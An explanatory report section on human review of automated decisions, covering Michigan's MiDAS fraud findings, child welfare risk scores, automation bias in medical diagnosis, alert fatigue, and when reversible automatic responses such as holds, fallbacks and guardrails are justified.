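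The 93 percent error rate often given in news reports comes from an earlier, partial review that covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases (Associated Press, 2017). The 85 percent from the completed review is the better estimate of the error rate for findings the computer made alone.

It is not a false alarm rate for the original flags, however. According to the agency, most of the people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. In those cases the flag had found a real overpayment, but the system had applied the wrong remedy. The suitable response was to ask for repayment without accusing anyone of fraud.

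A reversal also doesn't always mean that the agency established what had happened. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on cases with some staff involvement, attributes 72 percent of reversals to averaging quarterly wages. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were reluctant to do. The court also notes that the reviewers overturned every finding that rested only on a missing answer. Some of these people may have committed fraud, but the agency didn't have the evidence to say so.

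The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator suggests that human involvement helped, but the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. A reviewer may also add little, because a person who applies the rule that produced an error will usually repeat it. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, staff could make fraud findings by following the same fixed rules as the computer.

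The number of findings that involved no person is also disputed. In a lawsuit, the agency estimated that only about 14.8 percent might have been fully automatic, but in its review it attributed 40,195 findings to the computer, or 64 percent of the cases reviewed. The two figures are probably based on different definitions.

The harm from a wrong finding could be severe. The agency demanded that Patti Jo Cahoo, who later sued, repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. Refunds averaged much less, about $470 per reversed finding, partly because the agency had often collected nothing. But refunds don't measure the distress of a false accusation, or the hardship of losing wages and waiting years to get them back.

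Delay, on the other hand, would have done the agency little harm. MiDAS searched the previous six years, so many of the claims were old, and an overpayment from 2010 would not have grown while someone called the employer to ask which weeks the person had worked. Because a wrong finding did much more harm than a delay, the case for review before acting was very strong. The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and has since left them to trained staff.

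## What human review adds and where automatic action is justified

Michigan's agency handed its fraud decisions back to trained staff. Such a change helps only if people can recognise the software's errors and have time to look at the cases. Most evidence on whether they can do this comes from medicine and social work.

### False zeros in a child welfare score

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing its child welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which calls to investigate. A model computed the score from government records about the people involved. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a fault in which some live database queries wrongly returned zeros, much like the quiet customer's missing log. Most scores were still correct or nearly so, but some were far off. The researchers recomputed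 the scores staff should have seen and compared them with 17 months of decisions.

Staff were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and around 30 percent of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. More than half of the investigated calls whose scores were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated calls.

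Staff were less good at disregarding scores that were too high. If the score for the risk of a child's removal from home was 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. They investigated 66 percent of calls with such scores, and 57 percent of the subset whose correct score was below 18.

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past decisions, so they couldn't test what helped staff catch the errors. They suggest that staff may have caught them because they had heard the call, could open the original records, which had the correct values, and had learned the job before the score existed. People who learn the job with the score might do worse. Staff may also have corrected individual decisions without realising that the score had a fault, since the tool didn't show its inputs.

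### What a reviewer needs to see

If a reviewer sees only the quiet customer's zero and the 70 percent estimate, the reviewer has no more information than the detector. A useful review screen would show:

- the source record, including the raw log and the time of the phone's last contact
- the prediction, along with last month's 6 percent
- the outlier score and the features that raised it
- similar past cases and how they turned out
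- the consequence of each choice, such as the cost of an unnecessary discount and of a lost customer

A reviewer can also know or find out things that the system doesn't record. They might remember that a popular artist left the service last week, or they could phone the customer.

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a sharp rise in hospital alerts about patients without the right isolation precautions. The rise came in April 2023, around the time universal masking ended, and staff at one site accounted for most of the overrides. The dashboards showed the trend but not the reason for it. A technical group found no logical errors or software changes, but interviews with people outside the technical team uncovered several contributing factors.

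### Deference to the model

Even a reviewer with the full record may trust the prediction too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

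They had the source record, the image itself, in front of them. Another mammography experiment suggests that people may examine the record less carefully after seeing a prediction. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the typical reader's rate of detecting cancer fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer, and readers spent less time looking.

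Some agreement with wrong advice is coincidence, because a hard case can mislead a person and a program in the same way. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how much in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, in which thirteen family doctors held 260 simulated consultations about difficult cases. An AI assistant made suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them only in a randomly chosen subset. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time if they had seen it and 38.8 percent of the time if they hadn't. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant.

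The assistant still helped overall. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 percent of consultations with it and 62.3 percent of those without it, although consultations with it took 10.7 percent longer. The comparison favours the assistant somewhat, because doctors without it could not look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

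Whether advice helps overall depends on how often it is right. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, correct feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8, so the feedback would help overall if it were right more than 26 percent of the time. For students, who gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, that threshold rises to 42 percent. A model's accuracy on outliers could fall below the students' threshold, as it did for Guérin and colleagues' classifier on the brightest photographs (38 percent).

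An outlier flag can make people defer less to a model. In one experiment from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), 800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that greatly overpriced one-bedroom apartments with three bathrooms. About half the participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination. Their estimates were more accurate than the other participants' and further from the model's.

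The message was more helpful than most real flags because it named the unusual feature and appeared only on the two of eight apartments where the model was badly wrong. At 3 percent precision, 97 of every 100 such messages would be false alarms, and people might soon stop reading them. The earlier experiments in the series also found that people would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting the model's price unchanged, which supports reviewing flagged cases before ordinary ones.

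Reviewers may not do better than the model on flagged cases. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) reports that people working with an AI system did no better than the system alone on out-of-distribution inputs, although the gap between the two was generally smaller than on ordinary inputs. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* suggests having people record their own judgement before they see the model's, which is an easy precaution.

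### Volume and delay

Even at two minutes each, reviewing the 30,920 daily flags from the earlier example would take about 1,030 hours. Ten reviewers working eight hours each could check 2,400 of them.

If the reviewers pick flags at random, they will see about 74 of the 950 real problems, compared with about 725 if they start with the highest scores and the scores follow the two bell curves from the AUROC example. Starting with the highest scores works only if real problems score higher than harmless rarities, and the café could be near the top of the list every day.

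Too many alerts also lead people to ignore them, as when Meta's engineers silenced theirs. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 percent of its alerts in 2023. The article attributes this low rate to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model's failures.

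A two-minute review can also delay action by hours if no reviewer is working. If a flag arrives at six in the evening and the reviewers start at eight the next morning, the delay is 14 hours. That may be acceptable for a discount, but sepsis can become much worse in that time. The review article *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* suggests that the benefit of one sepsis alert system may depend heavily on how quickly clinicians confirm the alerts.

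### Which parts of monitoring people still do

Naveed and colleagues recorded how much of the monitoring described in their 94 sources is automated. Most detection techniques run automatically, and so does alerting, but people still do much of the work of choosing what to monitor and investigating the results. The most commonly reported difficulty, in 31 sources, was tracing a fault to its origin.

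Their account of responses is less clear. They conclude that people are still substantially involved in responding, but elsewhere they describe response techniques as mostly automated. This is probably because they list only two techniques, retraining and guardrails that block or alter unacceptable content. Other remedies, such as repairing a broken log, usually need a person.

There is little direct evidence about how well any of this works in practice, including whether a monitor helps its users make better decisions. Apart from the nine evaluations in live use mentioned earlier, only two sources report a user study.

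Language models can take over some of the investigation. In AlertGuardian, which Yu and colleagues built for a large internet company, a language model receives the alerts that remain after filtering. It looks up internal documents and past incidents, then writes a summary with a likely cause and a recommended fix. Yu and colleagues report that the diagnoses were 90.5 percent accurate and the recommended actions 98.5 percent accurate. They used a smaller model for the filtering because a language model would have been too slow and expensive for so many alerts.

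The system was less reliable when it proposed permanent changes. Language model agents suggested improvements to 1,174 alert rules, and engineers accepted 375, or 32 percent. Applying every suggestion automatically would have included 799 changes that the engineers had not accepted. Some of those might have been good, but a bad one could hide real failures for months. By contrast, an agent's mistaken summary wastes some of an engineer's time if the engineer checks it before acting.

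### Responses from easiest to hardest to undo

The comparison in the previous section supports automatic action when a wrong action would do little harm. A wrong action usually does less harm if the company can undo it, so reversibility is a useful guide to which actions can run without prior review. The order below is approximate because it depends on how a company carries out each step.

| Response | What the company can't get back | When it can run automatically |
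|---|---|---|
| Log the flag | Almost nothing | Always, if the log protects personal data |
| Alert someone | The person's time and attention | When the number of alerts fits the staff available |
| Hold the action | The time lost | When waiting does little harm and the hold has a deadline |
| Use a fallback | The effects of a worse answer | When tests on flagged inputs show that the fallback does less harm than the model |
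| Block the request | A customer who gives up | When a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, and the customer can appeal |
| Roll back the model | Improvements lost in the meantime | When the problem began with a release and the old version still works with current data |
| Retrain the model | The effects of the new model's decisions | When the new model stays out of use until someone has checked its data |
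| Delete the record | The record | Only when another copy exists |

A hold suits the quiet customer, but it needs a deadline, because a hold that nobody reviews eventually has the same effect as a refusal. If the subscription runs out in 30 days, the service could hold the offer for three days and then send it if nobody has reviewed it, since an unnecessary discount costs less than a lost customer.

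A program can move a suspicious record to a separate store instead of deleting it, and leave it out of training until someone decides whether to use it. NASA's team could reprocess its low ozone readings because the software had kept them.

Three safeguards make automatic steps safer. The first is a rate limit, like the cap of 400 offers a month in the earlier example.

A program that corrects data automatically should also record enough to reverse each correction. If it replaces a false zero with 30 hours of listening, it should store the original zero, the new value, the rule it applied and every prediction that used the new value. An engineer who finds that the rule was wrong can then restore the zeros and recompute the predictions. But an email can't be undone once it is sent, so the program should make the correction well before any message goes out.

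The remaining safeguard is for people to review a random sample of the actions afterwards. If reviewers check 300 actions and find no mistakes, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all the actions are wrong. At two minutes per action, the review takes ten hours, however many actions the system has taken.

The sample is much less useful for finding problems that the detector missed. In the example with a million requests, 50 problems are among the 969,080 unflagged requests. A random sample of 300 unflagged requests would have only about a 1 in 65 chance of including any of them. Complaints, late labels and independent records are more practical ways to find missed problems.

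### When waiting for a person is worse

A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 3.6 kilometres during a two-minute review, so it has to respond to an unfamiliar scene automatically. People can still decide the response in advance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes an update strategy that sets out what to do immediately when a monitor raises an alert, how to assess the impact and how to correct the underlying problem. Engineers can do the assessment and correction after the vehicle is safe.

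The immediate action also has to be safe when the flag is a false alarm. TERMon's simpler alarm rule gives a false alarm every five minutes. At that rate, a car that slowed slightly each time would be irritating, but one that made an emergency stop on a motorway would be dangerous. Responding mildly to the first flags and more strongly if they continue would reduce that risk, but it would delay the full response to a real hazard. The inspection robot tested by Ho and colleagues can start by zooming in for another look, which does no harm if nothing is wrong.

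Guardrails on language models also have to act immediately, because the company can't take back a harmful answer once a user has read it. They can check a user's message before the model receives it, or the model's answer before the user sees it. In the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, guardrails always run without human approval.

Suppose the music service's support chatbot answers 50,000 questions a day and a guardrail wrongly blocks 1 percent of the answers. The 500 customers affected can rephrase the question or ask for a person. If the guardrail also blocks one answer that contains another customer's home address, it prevents harm that no later review could undo. Automatic blocking is reasonable here because a wrong block does little harm compared with what a missed answer can do. It would be harder to justify for a chatbot that people rely on in emergencies, where blocking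 an answer could do serious harm.

A guardrail usually detects content that breaks a rule, whereas an outlier detector flags unusual inputs. A question about Roman law is unusual for the music service but breaks no rule, so blocking it would gain nothing. A request to see someone else's account should not get through, even if it looks ordinary.

If the chatbot can also cancel subscriptions, a hold may be better than a block. The system could ask the customer to confirm the cancellation and keep the account recoverable for a week. Naveed and colleagues list the explanation of automated actions as an open problem. Without an explanation, it is harder for a customer to contest a wrong block or for an engineer to correct the rule.

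### The sepsis alerts that a hospital switched off

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused a sepsis model made by Epic, a supplier of medical record software, after nurses reported getting too many alerts. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts the model would produce at a fixed threshold in four health systems, including Michigan's. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 9 percent of patients (953 of 10,159) triggered an alert on an average day. Three weeks after it, 21 percent did (1,363 of 6,634).

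Part of that rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only from 9 to 14 percent. The rest of the rise came from 410 additional alerts a day.

The increase doesn't prove that the model was wrong more often, because the remaining patients were sicker on average and Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. But COVID-19 patients were probably unlike the patients in the model's training data, since the model was in use before the disease arrived. Even a correct alert might have prompted an unsuitable response, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections.

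Pausing the alerts was sensible given what the hospital knew. Nurses had little time to spare, and the hospital could turn the alerts back on. Staff could still look for sepsis in the usual way. The pause may have delayed treatment for some patients, but the alert counts can't show how many.

When alerts rose by 43 percent across the 24 hospitals, an automatic rule could have paused the model. But the same rule would also pause it during an outbreak of bacterial sepsis, when the hospital would need it most. No one could distinguish the two situations from the alert count alone, but doctors and nurses also knew that a new disease had arrived.

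*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model that compares each patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data are too unlike those examples, COMPOSER returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk score. The cause could be an unfamiliar patient or a recording fault, such as too many missing measurements.

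In tests on past data from two hospital systems, COMPOSER withheld about 20 percent of predictions for periods without sepsis and 8 percent for periods with it. Typically, about 1 percent of patients with sepsis had every relevant prediction withheld. In one intensive care dataset, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. For a 20-bed unit, that would be about one false alarm an hour instead of six.

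Withholding predictions may not account for all of that improvement, because the two models also differ in other ways. Precision rose only from 23.0 to 24.3 percent. If both models caught the same share of cases, such a large fall in false alarms should have raised it much more. Alarms may have been counted differently for the two measures. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what staff should do with an indeterminate result. They suggest separating these results by cause, so that missing data could lead to a recommendation for more laboratory tests.

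COMPOSER later went into use at two emergency departments in San Diego, where nurses received its alerts and decided whether to call a doctor. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, report an average of 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses closed only 5.9 percent of alerts without acknowledging them, and for more than half they said they would notify a doctor immediately. The acknowledgement rate was much higher than the 13 percent at the other health system, and the small number of alerts in San Diego may be one reason.

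After COMPOSER was launched, 9.5 percent of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model had forecast 11.4 percent without it, so Boussina and colleagues estimate that 22 more patients survived over five months. But the death rate before the launch was 10.3 percent, so more than half of the estimated improvement depends on the forecast that the rate would otherwise have risen. The reduction was statistically significant at one hospital but not at the other.

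The study was not randomised, and it did not measure harm to patients who received antibiotics but did not have sepsis. It did not compare COMPOSER with a version that never withheld a prediction, or with one that alerted doctors directly, so it can't separate the automatic step's contribution from the nurses'.
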